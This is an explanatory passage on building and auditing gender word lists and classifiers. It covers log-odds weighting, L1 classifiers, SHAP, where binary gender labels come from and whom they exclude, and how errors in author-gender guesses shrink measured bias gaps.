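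That threshold is lenient when a researcher tests a whole vocabulary. Among 10,000 words that women and men used equally, about 500 would pass it by chance.

A word can have a *z*-score far from zero even when women and men use it at similar rates. If women write "the" 5,000 times in 100,000 words and men 5,500 times, with an imaginary count of 1,300, the log-odds difference is only about −0.08. But *z* is about −4.6, further from zero than for the word that women used three times as often as men. More text would push *z* further still, even if nobody's habits changed. Weighting words by *z* would partly measure how common they are, so it seems sensible to use *z* to decide which words belong on a list and the log-odds difference to weight them.

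The method needs little computing power and works for phrases as well as words. *Pick a Fight or Bite your Tongue* (2020) used it to give each of 527 idioms a gender score. *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025), which compares explanations written by people and by language models, used it because it suits collections that are small or of unequal size.

The formula treats each occurrence of a word as independent evidence, so 60 uses by one woman count as much as one use each by 60 women. It also weights each word without regard to the other words in the text, so adding the weights together can count the same evidence more than once.

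### Weighting words together with a classifier

Sap and colleagues note that people who often mention "hair" are also more likely to mention "brushing", "style" and "cut". If a one-word comparison gives "hair" and "brushing" 2 points each, someone who writes "I was brushing my hair" gets 4 points for a single activity, even though the second word adds little new information about the author.

They avoided this by setting all the weights at once with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. Their main source was Facebook, where they selected 75,394 users who gave English as their main language, were under 65, had stated their age and gender, and had written at least 1,000 words of status updates. Together these users had written more than 300 million words. The researchers trained the classifier on 72,874 of the users and tested it on others.

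They also used 14,006 bloggers from a 2004 collection and 10,000 Twitter users for training. The gender lexicon they released combines all three sources, which explains the figure of about 97,000 people on its download page, WWBP's *Lexica*.

A program first split the texts into words, emoticons and hashtags. The researchers kept only those that at least 1% of users had used, and calculated what share of each user's words each one made up. Each user then counted as one example, however much they had written. This reduces the influence of a prolific writer, such as a woman who blogs about sailing, because she would be only one of thousands of women.

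The next step was to fit a linear support vector classifier. It looks for weights that place women's totals above zero and men's below it, while keeping the weights small. In simplified form, it minimises:

total error + α × sum of the absolute values of the weights

A user adds nothing to the error if their total is on the correct side of zero by at least a set margin. Otherwise, the error grows with how far the total falls short of that margin. The second part of the objective is an L1 penalty, and α controls its strength. A word gets a nonzero weight only if that weight reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty, so many weights are exactly zero and the list is shorter.

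The penalty also makes individual weights hard to interpret. If "hair" and "brushing" occurred equally often in every text, weights of 2 and 0 would give the same scores and the same penalty as weights of 1 and 1, so the classifier could end up with either pair. A word with zero weight may therefore be a good marker whose information another word already provides.

Training also sets the intercept, the constant that the user of the lexicon adds to a text's weighted word frequencies.

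Take this text of 20 words:

"We had a lovely weekend, but the engine failed on the way home, so we took a train back instead."

Suppose that "lovely" has a weight of +6, "we" of +1 and "engine" of −5, that the other words are not on the list, and that the intercept is −0.1. These are invented numbers. The contributions are:

- "lovely": 6 × 1/20 = 0.30
- "we": 1 × 2/20 = 0.10
- "engine": −5 × 1/20 = −0.25
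- intercept: −0.10

The total is 0.05, so the text counts as female. Replacing "lovely" with "short" would keep the text at 20 words but lower the total to −0.25, so it would count as male.

The intercept matters most for texts with few listed words. In this example, a text with none would score −0.1 and count as male. An auditor who forgot to add the intercept would mislabel every text whose weighted frequencies summed to at least 0 but less than 0.1. The intercept cancels out if the auditor only compares the average scores of two models.

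A total far from zero does not necessarily mean that a text is strongly masculine or feminine. Sap and colleagues trained the classifier to separate two groups, and nothing in that procedure makes a score of 2 twice as feminine as a score of 1. DLATK's *Intro Prediction / Classification / Predictive Lexica*, a tutorial that applies the lexicon to bloggers, shows scores such as −4.28 and 3.23 but tells users to look only at the sign.

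Monroe and colleagues had a more basic objection, that using classifiers for this purpose works backwards. A senator's party influences the senator's words, not the reverse, but a classifier predicts party from words. They also pointed out that researchers already know each senator's party and have no need to predict it. Bamman and colleagues acknowledged a similar reversal in their Twitter study. Sociolinguists normally use gender to predict how people speak, but the study's classifier used the 10,000 most frequent words and symbols to predict gender.

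The best way to weight words depends on what the weights are for. Comparing words one at a time is better for finding out which words women favour, while a classifier is better for guessing an unknown author's gender because that requires weights that work well together. Bamman and colleagues used a classifier to see how well words predict gender and tested each word separately to find the markers. Auditors often take a list made for prediction and treat its individual words as evidence of how women and men write, which L1 weights in particular can't support.

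### Reading weights out of a neural model

A linear classifier gives "bag" the same weight wherever it appears. Neural language models can take the surrounding words into account, but they contain no list of word weights, so researchers have to estimate how much each word affects the output.

Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, did this with 8,992 letters supporting applicants to an American training programme for anaesthetists. The labels record the gender of the applicant, not of the doctor who wrote the letter, so any markers that emerge concern how people write about women and men.

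The researchers replaced the applicants' names with placeholders and changed masculine words such as "he", "Mr" and "father" to their feminine equivalents in every letter. They then trained three neural models to guess the applicant's gender from the edited letters. With the original pronouns and titles, a small model called DistilBERT was right 99.9% of the time. After the changes, it was right 63.3% of the time, and the other two models, RoBERTa and Llama 2, were right about 61% of the time.

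DistilBERT's 63% accuracy, which Alexander and colleagues describe as well above chance, is lower than the 69% a program would score by always answering "male", because 69% of the letters were about men. It is fairer to average the accuracy on women's letters (40%) and men's letters (74%), which gives 57%. A program that ignored the letters would average 50%, however often it guessed "male". The letters seem to contain some remaining clues, but they are weak.

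To find the clues, the researchers used SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among the words of a text. It considers the model's output with and without a word, in combination with different selections of the other words, and averages the changes. Suppose a letter contains only two relevant words, "humble" and "research", and the model's probability that the applicant is male is:

- 0.5 with neither word
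- 0.7 with "humble" alone
- 0.6 with "research" alone
- 0.7 with both

Adding "humble" raises the probability by 0.2 if "research" is absent and by 0.1 if it is present, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.15. The same calculation gives "research" a value of 0.05. Together they account for the whole rise from 0.5 to 0.7.

Averaging each word's SHAP values over many letters gives something like a weighted word list. "Humanitarian", "delightful", "wonderful" and "children" shifted the models' predictions towards a female applicant, and "respectful", "humble", "military" and "combat" towards a male one. For Llama 2, these averages came from only 100 letters because the calculation takes a lot of computing power.

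The averages also hide how a word's effect changes with context, which is what makes a neural model different. If "humble" raises the probability in one sentence and lowers it in another, its average may be close to zero. The values describe the model, including its mistakes, so values from a model that misses 60% of the women's letters are not very reliable evidence of how people write about women.

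Alexander and colleagues tested the words by hiding them and retraining the models. DistilBERT's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 59.7%. Llama 2's accuracy rose from 61% to 69%, but the average of its accuracy on women's letters and its accuracy on men's letters fell to exactly 50%. A model that answered "male" every time would get the same results, so the retrained Llama 2 had apparently stopped distinguishing between letters. The researchers also report a much larger drop for Llama 2 than for DistilBERT, on a measure that combines the results for women and men. They treat this drop as a sign that Llama 2 had relied on the hidden words, but it is weak evidence of that.

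They also counted how often hiding a word changed DistilBERT's prediction, using letters that the first version of the model had classified correctly and the retrained version had misclassified. Hiding "leadership" changed the prediction from male to female about 9 times and from female to male 3 times, so the word seemed to push the model towards "male". "Research" and "support" had the same effect, but all three words were more frequent in the letters about women.

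With so few cases, this could be chance, or "leadership" could indicate a man once the model accounts for the rest of the letter. Either way, a list made by counting words would give "leadership" the opposite sign to a list made from the model's behaviour.

### Literature or data

Auditors sometimes call a word list "sociolinguistic", which suggests that linguists' research supports it. They may have taken the words, the direction of each weight, or its size from that research, or they may only have cited it after making the list.

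Sociolinguistic research seldom shows how much weight a word should get. The effect sizes from studies of conversation apply to whole groups of expressions, such as hedges, and don't give a weight for "kind of" in an email. Anyone who wants such weights has to assign them by judgement or calculate them from labelled texts. The markers in the two visa requests come from sociolinguistic studies and have no weights. One version contains more of them than the other.

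The table shows where the words and weights come from in the main examples.

| Method | Source of the words | What sets the size of a weight | What the weight reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made list (Gaucher and colleagues) | Published lists of traits | Nothing, since all words count equally | Stereotypes of women and men |
| Ratings (Scott and colleagues) | The researchers' selection | The panel's average rating | The panel's associations |
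| One-word comparison (Monroe and colleagues) | All words in the texts | How much the two groups' usage differs | The speaker's or author's group |
| Linear classifier (Sap and colleagues) | Words that at least 1% of users wrote | How much the word helps to separate the groups, given the other words | Author gender |
| Neural model with SHAP (Alexander and colleagues) | Words that occur at least 20 times in the letters | The word's average effect on the model's output | The applicant's gender |

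Many lists combine words from different sources. For example, a list might contain 40 hedges and tag questions from Lakoff's work and 460 words from Facebook data. If two chatbots get different scores and the Facebook words account for 90% of the gap, the audit mainly measures Facebook vocabulary, even if its introduction focuses on Lakoff. An auditor can check this by scoring each part of the list separately.

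It is harder to detect a list whose maker started with data but kept only the words that matched expectations. Someone may reasonably keep "lovely" because Lakoff mentioned it and drop "xbox" because it looks like an accident of the sample. But the finished list will then seem to confirm the same literature that was used to choose its words.

### Style and topic

As "Xbox" shows, every method that starts from labelled texts produces weights that mix style with topic, sometimes very unevenly. *The Knesset Corpus* (2024) applied the log-odds method to speeches in the Israeli parliament, keeping only words that occurred more than 30 times for each gender. The researchers use the result as a list of topics that women and men raised, and mention only a few words that seemed to them to reflect style, including "yes" for women and "isn't" and "against" for men. Even "against" may reflect a speaker's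 politics more than how men talk.

The recommendation letters allow a rough estimate of how much topic contributes. Alexander and colleagues sorted the letters' sentences into 251 topics and trained a simpler program using only the topics in each letter. It correctly identified 48% of the women's letters and 63% of the men's, an average of about 56%, compared with 57% for DistilBERT, which used the full text. Much of what DistilBERT could detect may therefore have been subject matter. "Military" and "combat" probably appear because some applicants had served in the armed forces, so removing those words from a letter would remove information about the applicant's career.

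Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing texts on the same subject. Monroe and colleagues call separating topics a crucial step before comparing words. When they compared female and male senators, they used only Democrats' speeches about abortion, so that neither party nor general subject could explain the result. The most prominent difference was whether senators spoke of a "woman" or a "mother". Both words refer to the same person, but the choice between them is part of the political argument, and few people would call it a matter of style.

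Another option is to delete topic words from a finished list. This is easy with "engine" and "xbox", but pronouns also depend on topic, because a person who writes about family will use "she" and "we" more than one who writes about tax law. Someone has to decide which words count as topic words, and two careful researchers could decide differently.

Audits that compare models work better when every model gets the same tasks. Otherwise, the weights can make a difference in subject matter look like a difference in gendered style.

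## Where the gender labels come from and whom they leave out

Every method that learns word weights from texts by women and men needs someone to label each text with its author's gender. Most datasets use a binary label, which can only be "male" or "female". The label's meaning depends on whether the author chose it on a form or a stranger guessed it from a photograph, but the label looks the same either way.

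### What each kind of label records

The most direct source of a gender label is the author. *The Blog Authorship Corpus*, a free research collection of 681,288 posts by 19,320 bloggers on blogger.com, includes the gender each blogger gave. It dates from August 2004 and is very probably the blog collection that Sap and colleagues used for part of their lexicon. Many of the bloggers have "unknown" as their industry or star sign, but all of them have a gender, so the corpus leaves out bloggers who gave none and doesn't show how many there were.

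A two-option form records which option someone picked on a particular site. This will match most people's gender, though some may have been joking or hiding their identity. Larson (2017), in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, calls self-identification the "gold standard" but found that studies of blogs and social media often didn't report basic facts, such as which options the site offered and how many users gave no answer. People who decline to answer may write differently from those who do answer. If so, excluding them could make the differences between women and men look larger or smaller than they are.

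The same doubt applies to Sap and colleagues' main dataset of Facebook users. Larson dates Facebook's open text box for gender to 2015, several years after these users wrote their posts, so they most likely chose the "stated gender" used to build the lexicon from only two options.

Bamman and colleagues matched Twitter users' first names to population records, a method that gives only the usual gender of people with each name. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, point out that a name's usual gender can depend on the language, as with "Jean" in French and English. Researchers can drop ambiguous names, but the remaining sample then favours the cultural majority, whose names the records cover best.

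Other profile details are weaker evidence. Larson describes a 2010 study that found Twitter users through sororities, fraternities and hygiene products for women or men. A word list made from such data would partly reflect the vocabulary of American student clubs. In another study, researchers labelled blogs using names, explicit statements and language they considered typical of one gender. Using language to assign the labels would make a word list circular, because the list would include the words the researchers had used to label the blogs.

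Annotators' guesses record perceived gender. *Overview of the 2nd Author Profiling Task at PAN 2014* (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2014) describes how PAN, a series of competitions for text-analysis software, used both guesses and stated gender in the same year. For the blogs, the organisers searched LinkedIn for people who linked to a personal blog. Two annotators independently judged each person's gender from their photo and name, and a third settled disagreements. The organisers discarded anyone whose gender seemed unclear, and they used the same procedure for Twitter.

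For hotel reviews, the organisers took each reviewer's gender from their TripAdvisor profile. They removed reviews by people who gave no age or gender, very short reviews, and reviews not in English, which left 58,101 of the original 235,793.

A program's guess of "female" was therefore counted as correct for a blog if the annotators had taken the blogger for a woman, and for a hotel review if the reviewer had chosen "female". The two kinds of label probably agree for most people, but if a program did better on blogs than on reviews, the difference in labels could explain some of the gap.

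A label can also come from gendered words in the text. For *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called GECO from 1,610 sentences in Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular books, writing a male, a female and a non-binary form of each. In one version, they changed only the gendered words that refer to the sentence's subject, so "She touches the heart of her Aunt" became "He touches the heart of his Aunt". In the other, they changed every gendered word, so "Aunt" also became "Uncle".

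These labels describe the character in the sentence, not the Wikipedia editor who wrote it. That suits the dataset's purpose, which is to test methods, such as SHAP, that explain a model's decisions. Only the gendered words differ between the forms, so a good explanation of why a model answered "female" should point to "she" and "her". A word list trained on GECO would contain little except pronouns and family terms.

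The non-binary form uses "they", which English speakers also use for groups and for people whose gender they don't know. "They touch the heart of their Parent's Sibling" gives readers little reason to think the character is non-binary.

| Source of the label | What it records | Example | Main gap or error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-option form | The option a person chose | *The Blog Authorship Corpus*, probably | People who gave no answer, or for whom neither option was right |
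| First name | The usual gender of people with that name | Bamman and colleagues | People with unusual or ambiguous names |
| Stated gender on a profile | What a person told a website | Hotel reviews in Rangel and colleagues | People who left the field blank |
| Annotators' guesses | How a person looks to strangers | Blogs and Twitter in Rangel and colleagues | People whose gender seemed unclear |
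| Words in the text | The gender of a person in the text | Wilming and colleagues | The author, whose gender plays no part |

### What goes wrong with two labels

Non-binary people do not identify exclusively as men or as women. On a form with only those two options, a non-binary blogger can skip the question and be left out of the data, or choose an option and be counted as a man or a woman. An annotator who sees the blogger's photo will either discard the blog or assign it to one of the two groups.

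Neither outcome is likely to change the weights of a large word list much, because non-binary authors are a small share of most samples. The greater effect is on the non-binary authors whom the finished list scores, because it will always give them a wrong answer. The list's published accuracy will not reflect these errors, because its test data have the same two labels.

Discarding unclear cases can also distort the comparison between women and men. The PAN annotators kept only people whose photo and name clearly suggested one gender. If such people write in more gender-typical ways, the blogs would show larger differences than a random sample. Rangel and colleagues did not test this.

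Researchers also often treat sex, gender identity, names and appearance as the same thing. Devinney and colleagues point to a widely used list of words "associated with gender by definition" that includes "uterus", "penis" and "testosterone". They also cite papers that call the sentence "he gave birth" meaningless or biologically wrong, although some transgender men give birth. A transgender woman could be "female" on a form and "male" in records of her former name, and an annotator could label her either way. Someone who trains a word list on one of these labels and tests it on another may count correct answers as errors.

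Even people who give the same answer on the same form can mean different things by it. Larson compares a 76-year-old woman who has always lived in the United States with a 20-year-old who recently moved from Turkey to Germany. Both might call themselves female but have quite different ideas of what that involves.

Labels also stay fixed when people change. A blogger who came out as a transgender man in 2010 still has his 2004 label in every copy of the blog corpus. Conversely, researchers who take gender from a current profile may apply it to posts written many years earlier.

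A model with two classes can assign only those two. Sap and colleagues' cut-off at zero, for example, labels every text female or male, whoever wrote it. A score near zero does not indicate a non-binary author, because a text can score near zero when it has few listed words or when its masculine and feminine words cancel out, and both are common in writing by women and men. An auditor could label such texts "uncertain", but that would describe the score, not the author.

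A study that starts with two categories can find only evidence that fits them, a problem that Bamman and colleagues, quoted by Larson, call a "house of mirrors." In *Some Myths About Bias*, Calado makes a related criticism, arguing that methods that represent words as lists of numbers assume gender relations are symmetrical and zero-sum. A weighted word list with a single scale has the same structure, since any word that makes a text more feminine also makes it less masculine. Gaucher and colleagues avoid this by calculating separate percentages for masculine and feminine words, so a job advertisement can score high on both.

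### How common binary labels are

Devinney and colleagues examined 176 papers on gender bias in language technology and found that 90% considered only women and men. The share was 94% (118 of 126) in the first round, which covered papers collected in mid-2020, and 82% (41 of 50) in the second, a random sample of papers from 2020 and 2021. Other papers sometimes cite "over 93%", which is the result of the first round alone.

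About half of the papers in each round never clearly explained what they meant by gender. Roughly a fifth of the papers in the first round and about a third in the second noted that gender is not binary but used binary methods anyway. Only one paper in the first round and four in the second went beyond two genders in both their theory and their methods.

Most of the papers that Devinney and colleagues reviewed were about the people whom texts describe, so they identified gender by pronouns, word lists or pairs such as "king" and "queen". The review classified only six under author gender. In five of those, annotators inferred the writers' gender, and in the other, the writers stated it themselves.

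*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) reviews 304 papers and also finds that most treat gender as binary. Both reviews mainly cover work up to 2021, so they cannot show how common the practice is now.

### Tests that include other genders

Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee (2023), in *Auditing Gender Analyzers on Text Data*, tested three online tools that predict an author's gender. Two, uClassify and Readable, were commercial. The third, from the website HackerFactor, was free and worked much like a word list with fixed weights and a fixed formula. None could return "non-binary" as a result. The researchers ran the tools on 660,000 Reddit comments and 2.05 million Tumblr posts, of which 180,000 comments and about a million posts had a non-binary label.

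Even on texts by women and men, the tools were only 42% to 57% accurate, though Readable could also label a text "neutral", which lowered its accuracy. On Reddit, uClassify correctly labeled 95% of the women's comments and 13% of the men's.

uClassify labeled more than 91% of the texts by non-binary authors "female". Readable labeled at least 47% of them "female" and 16% to 18% "neutral". HackerFactor's labels were split almost evenly, and the paper is inconsistent about which site's texts the tool labeled "female" more often.

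Jaiswal and colleagues argue that these results spread the belief that non-binary people are effeminate. The uClassify figures are weak evidence of that, because it labeled nearly everyone's Reddit comments "female", including about 87% of the men's.

The researchers then trained a neural model, BERT, to choose between male, female and non-binary. When they trained and tested it on Reddit, it recognised 93% of the comments labelled non-binary. But only a little over 20% of the Reddit labels came from the people who wrote the comments. The researchers based the rest on the forum where a comment appeared, assuming that only people of the relevant gender posted there. Comments in a forum for non-binary people are often about gender, and one of the paper's examples discusses who may use "they/them". The model may have learned to recognise that subject, in which case it would probably misclassify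 the same person's comments on other subjects, such as a request for help with a printer.

Results across sites support this reading. A model trained on one site and tested on the other was right only 37% or 38% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. ChatGPT, tested on 1,500 texts from each site, was right about 76% of the time on Reddit and 40% on Tumblr. The Tumblr labels are better evidence because they came from bloggers' own descriptions of themselves. However, the researchers applied each description to all of a blog's posts, and some posts in the collection dated from 2008.

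A model can also treat people differently without guessing their gender. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues studied slurs that members of the targeted group use proudly or jokingly among themselves. They collected tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles and chose those that seemed harmless but that Detoxify, a program for detecting abuse, had rated highly toxic. They made 109 templates by replacing the slurs in these tweets with blanks, then filled the blanks with various slurs.

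Six gender-queer annotators judged whether each resulting post was harmful. The researchers use "gender-queer" as an umbrella term that includes transgender and non-binary people. The annotators considered 15.5% of the posts harmful if the author belonged to the group that the slur targets, and 82.4% if the author did not.

Five models then rated the posts. Dorn and colleagues scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two quantities:

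- precision: the share of flagged posts that are harmful
- recall: the share of harmful posts that the model flags

In 464 of the posts, the wording showed that the author belonged to the group, as when someone wrote "us". No model scored above 0.24 on these. GPT-3.5, given only basic instructions, caught 93% of the harmful posts, but about 95% of the posts it flagged were harmless.

F1 is a harsh measure here because the published figures imply that only about 15 of the 464 posts were harmful, so even a few false alarms would outnumber the correct ones. But GPT-3.5 raised many false alarms, since its precision and recall imply that it flagged over half of the posts. More context helped some models. When the researchers told Llama 2 that the author belonged to the group and gave it four worked examples, its F1 on the full set of such posts rose from 0.31 to 0.53.

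The researchers deliberately picked posts that Detoxify had misjudged, so the study doesn't show how often detectors make this mistake in ordinary use. But it shows a kind of error that a binary audit could easily miss. If the affected authors were spread evenly between "male" and "female", the two groups would have the same error rate, and the detector would seem fair.

In *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) studied how models use words for gender. They drew on gender performativity, a theory associated with the philosopher Judith Butler, which holds that people produce gender through repeated acts, including ways of speaking. In this view, a woman who says "lovely" follows an already feminine habit and also helps make the word feminine. The theory fits poorly with a method that treats words as clues to a fixed fact about the author.

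The researchers measured how likely each of 16 models was to continue a sentence with particular terms. After "The person who has testosterone is", for example, they compared the probabilities of "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary" and three other terms. They did this for ten sex characteristics and also measured the probabilities of 47 unrelated nouns, such as "windscreen".

All 16 models linked male characteristics to "a man" and female ones to "a woman", and larger models generally did so more strongly (the rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings). The models also differed in training data, but within each of the five model families the largest had a stronger link than the smallest. Some models gave "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" lower probabilities than a typical unrelated noun, perhaps partly because these words are rare.

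Hafner and colleagues also tested sentences such as "The person who is nonbinary has", followed by one of 110 illnesses. They compared the probability of each illness with its probability after "The person who is a man has":

log ratio = ln(probability after "nonbinary") − ln(probability after "a man")

If the probability of "anxiety" were 0.002 in the first case and 0.001 in the second (invented figures), the log ratio would be ln 2, or about 0.69. For transgender and non-binary terms, the ratios were consistently higher for mental illnesses than for physical ones. For "a woman", this was true of only some models. Hafner and colleagues reasonably warn that such associations could lead to misdiagnosis, but they measured how models complete short sentences and did not test medical advice.

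### What binary data can show

Binary labels are often good enough to reveal that a system treats women and men differently. Using only binary labels, Jaiswal and colleagues found that uClassify failed on most men's comments. A reviewer of Larson's paper worried that its advice to avoid using gender as a variable unless necessary would discourage researchers from checking systems for bias. Larson replied that gender is necessary for such checks.

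Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, show how much a purely binary comparison can reveal. They used GECO's male and female sentences and two other datasets to test whether six explanation methods work equally well for both genders. They ran 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, quality measure and random starting point. Explanation quality differed significantly between male and female texts in 72.4% of them, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The differences often remained when they trained models from scratch on GECO alone, where the male and female sentences are identical apart from the gendered words.

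Researchers also leave small groups out for practical reasons. Suppose an audit covers 10,000 authors, of whom 100 are non-binary and 4,950 are women, and a model is correct for 60% of each group. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points for the non-binary authors and 1.4 for the women, so a five-point gap between the groups could easily be due to chance. Word weights would be even less reliable, because one non-binary author who wrote constantly about beekeeping could make "hive" look like a non-binary marker.

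Binary studies can have the same problem. The PAN test set contained 78 English blogs, half by women and half by men. If a program classified 60% of the 39 women correctly, the margin of error would be about 15 points.

People in small groups are also easier to identify. Each file name in the blog corpus gives the blogger's gender, age, industry and star sign, and the file contains their posts. If only one blogger were non-binary, 41 and working in agriculture, a colleague might quickly recognise them and learn their gender, which they may have shared with a blogging site in 2004 but not with their employer.

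These are good reasons not to publish separate results for ten people, but they don't justify counting those people as women or men. Doing so makes the data less accurate and doesn't make the group any larger.

### Better labels

An open text box lets people describe their gender in their own words. Larson used one in an earlier study and received eight labels, including "F", "Fem", "Cis Male" and "Masculine". Larson then sorted them into two groups, "Gender F" and "Gender M", and acknowledged that the result was still binary, but readers could see how the grouping worked and object to it.

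A fixed list of several categories is easier to analyse, but someone has to choose the categories. Larson notes that an "other" option can seem insulting, while a very long list may alert participants that the study is about gender and change how they write. Combining the smaller categories gives more reliable numbers, but it assumes that, for example, agender and genderfluid people write alike or receive similar treatment.

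Some researchers use personality questionnaires instead. The Bem Sex Role Inventory, for example, treats independence as masculine and sympathy as feminine. It lets people fall anywhere between the extremes, but it measures how well they fit stereotypes from 1974. Larson cites an analysis in which women's masculinity scores rose steadily over 15 years, so the same answers mean something different today.

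Separate fields for stated and perceived gender would help with many audits, because the right label depends on the question. A researcher studying whether women and men use different words needs the gender that authors state, while one studying whether readers treat authors differently needs the gender that readers perceive. Larson gives the example of a teacher who may favour some students, where the genders that matter are the ones the teacher perceives. Having both fields would also show how often annotators guessed wrong.

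Targeted sampling deals with small numbers directly. In earlier work on news articles, Devinney and colleagues found that their category for neither men nor women mostly contained mixed groups, so they collected more texts to represent non-binary people adequately. They also praise Cao and Daumé for working with transgender communities and getting writers' permission to use their texts. But a targeted sample is likely to differ in topic and source from the rest of the data. If the non-binary texts come from support forums and the others from hotel reviews, a classifier will learn to tell forums from reviews, much as Jaiswal and colleagues' model may have done.

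The easiest improvement is to report who was left out, which researchers can do even with old datasets if the records still exist. They might write, "Of 12,000 users, 2,100 gave no gender and 90 gave an answer other than female or male. We excluded both groups." Readers would then know that the results cover about 82% of the users, and that most of the people excluded had not answered the question. When the records are gone, as seems true of many older collections, an auditor can still name the source of the labels and limit the claim to that source, as in "closer to the writing of bloggers who chose 'female' in 2004".

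## How accurate the scores are and what their errors do to an audit

Sap and colleagues tested their lexicon in 2014 on 1,000 randomly chosen Facebook users whose posts were not used to set the weights. The lexicon's label matched the user's stated gender 91.9% of the time. But the average user had posted 205 messages, which is far more text than a typical chatbot request contains.

### Less text, more errors

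When Sap and colleagues used only 100 messages from each user, accuracy fell slightly, to 90.1%. It was 79.6% with 20 messages, 63.5% with five and 55.4% with one. Women made up 61.7% of the test users, so always guessing "female" would have been right that often. Accuracy with five messages was only 1.8 points higher than that, which is within the margin of error of about 3 points, and accuracy with one message was lower.

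Judging by the size of the whole dataset, a message averaged about 20 words. A text that short contains few of the words on the list, so one chance word can decide the result, as "lovely" did in the 20-word example about the train.

The single-message result could be even weaker than it looks. A program that ignored the messages and labelled a random 73% of them "female" would also be correct about 55.4% of the time on this test set. Sap and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for women and men, so the figure doesn't show whether the lexicon can tell women's single messages from men's at all.

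### Other kinds of text

Weights learned from Facebook alone were right for 91.7% of Facebook users, 85.6% of Twitter users and 77.4% of bloggers. About 5 points of the 14-point drop from Facebook to blogs come from using Facebook weights on blogs, because weights learned from blogs were right for 82.4% of bloggers. The rest probably comes from blogs being harder to classify, since even the blog weights did slightly better on Facebook users (83.8%). The blog weights were learned from far fewer people, but adding the Facebook users to the training data didn't improve the result on blogs.

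The released lexicon, trained on all three sources, correctly predicted the gender of 82.0% of bloggers and 90.0% of Twitter users. All of this writing is from social media, so the figures are weak evidence of how accurate the lexicon would be on cover letters or requests to a chatbot.

### People who do not write as expected

Adding text beyond 100 messages raised the lexicon's accuracy by less than two points. A guessing game suggests one reason. For *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014) put tweets by 200 Dutch Twitter users online and invited visitors to guess each person's gender and age. Players saw 20 to 40 tweets per person, with names replaced and links removed. The researchers discarded guesses that didn't seem genuine, which left 41,989, or about 210 per Twitter user.

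Players who made at least seven guesses were right about gender 71% of the time on average, and a program that weighted single words was right 69% of the time. The majority's guess was right for 84% of the 200 people. Combining guesses removes individual players' mistakes but not those that most players share.

The majority misjudged 16 women and 16 men, and the program was also wrong about 21 of these 32 people. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that between 10.5% and 16% of the users did not write in the way the crowd associated with their sex. One was a 16-year-old boy who used heart symbols and wrote "lalaloveya", and 77% of 181 players took him for a girl. He mostly talked to female friends on Twitter and may have picked up their style. If so, seeing more of his tweets would only have made players surer of the wrong answer. Other people gave few clues either way. One 40-year-old woman joked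 about falling flat on her face just as the Dutch cabinet fell, and only 46% of players guessed her sex correctly.

Accuracy can exceed the crowd's 84%. The program was right about 11 of the 32 people the majority misjudged, so their tweets may have contained clues that players missed. The errors also followed a pattern, since players disagreed more about older women than about younger ones.

### Language models as guessers

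Some recent accuracy figures are higher than Sap and colleagues', but they depend on names. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 263 profiles from X, formerly Twitter. It classified gender correctly for 94% of them from the username and display name alone. Adding a short biography made no difference, adding one tweet raised accuracy to 95%, and adding two more raised it to 97%, a total gain of about eight people. The study did not test GPT-5 on tweets without the account's names. The annotators who assigned the labels had also used names, along with pronouns and selfies, and had left out anyone who seemed ambiguous.

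Accuracy is very different when a model has only the text. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), Yang, Raković and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an older model, 5,592 essays by American school students and allowed it to answer "uncertain". It named a gender for only about 8% of the essays and was right about 92% of those. Some of those students may have mentioned being a girl or a boy. If GPT-4o had guessed at random for the other essays, it would have been right about 53% of the time overall.

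In *Blog Data Showdown*, Sinshaw, He and colleagues (2025) trained several classifiers on 3,232 blog posts. The best one used word frequencies and was right 78.0% of the time, while one that used the neural model RoBERTa reached 74.5%. Adding a feature for whether a post contained "my wife", "my husband" or "my boyfriend" raised a classifier's accuracy by about one percentage point. An earlier study they cite reached 88.6% on the same posts, so newer methods aren't necessarily more accurate here.

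In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) tested six newer models on three students' handwritten answers to a question about happiness. The models had to match the answers to a 17-year-old male, a 28-year-old female and a 45-year-old male. Over repeated sessions, Claude Fable 5 got 94% of the matches right, GPT-5.6 Sol 63% and DeepSeek V4 23%, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. Three texts are too few to show how accurate a model is on writing in general.

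The 17-year-old had hedged his answer ("I am unsure if I am happy"), and the three weakest models assigned it to the woman in more than half of their sessions. Lee thinks the models associated formal, hedged writing with older people. They may also have associated it with women, and these three labels can't separate the two explanations. The same models reported an average confidence of 73% to 88%, so an auditor could not have removed the errors by keeping only confident answers.

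Claude Fable 5's result suggests that the strongest models may now guess gender from wording much better than GPT-4o did. Confirming this would require a large test on texts without names.

### How errors shrink a real gap

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot gives women and men complete answers equally often. The users' gender is not on record, so the auditor labels them with a word list. Assume that there are equal numbers of women and men, that the list is right for the same share *a* of each, and that its mistakes have nothing to do with the answers people get. If *W* is the true rate of complete answers for women and *M* the true rate for men, then:

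rate for people labelled "female" = *aW* + (1 − *a*)*M*

rate for people labelled "male" = *aM* + (1 − *a*)*W*

measured gap = (2*a* − 1) × (*W* − *M*)

When a word list mislabels some people's gender, each labelled group contains people from the other, which shrinks the measured gap between them. For example, if women get complete answers 60% of the time and men 70%, and the list is 80% accurate, the measured rates are 62% and 68%, a gap of 6 points instead of 10.

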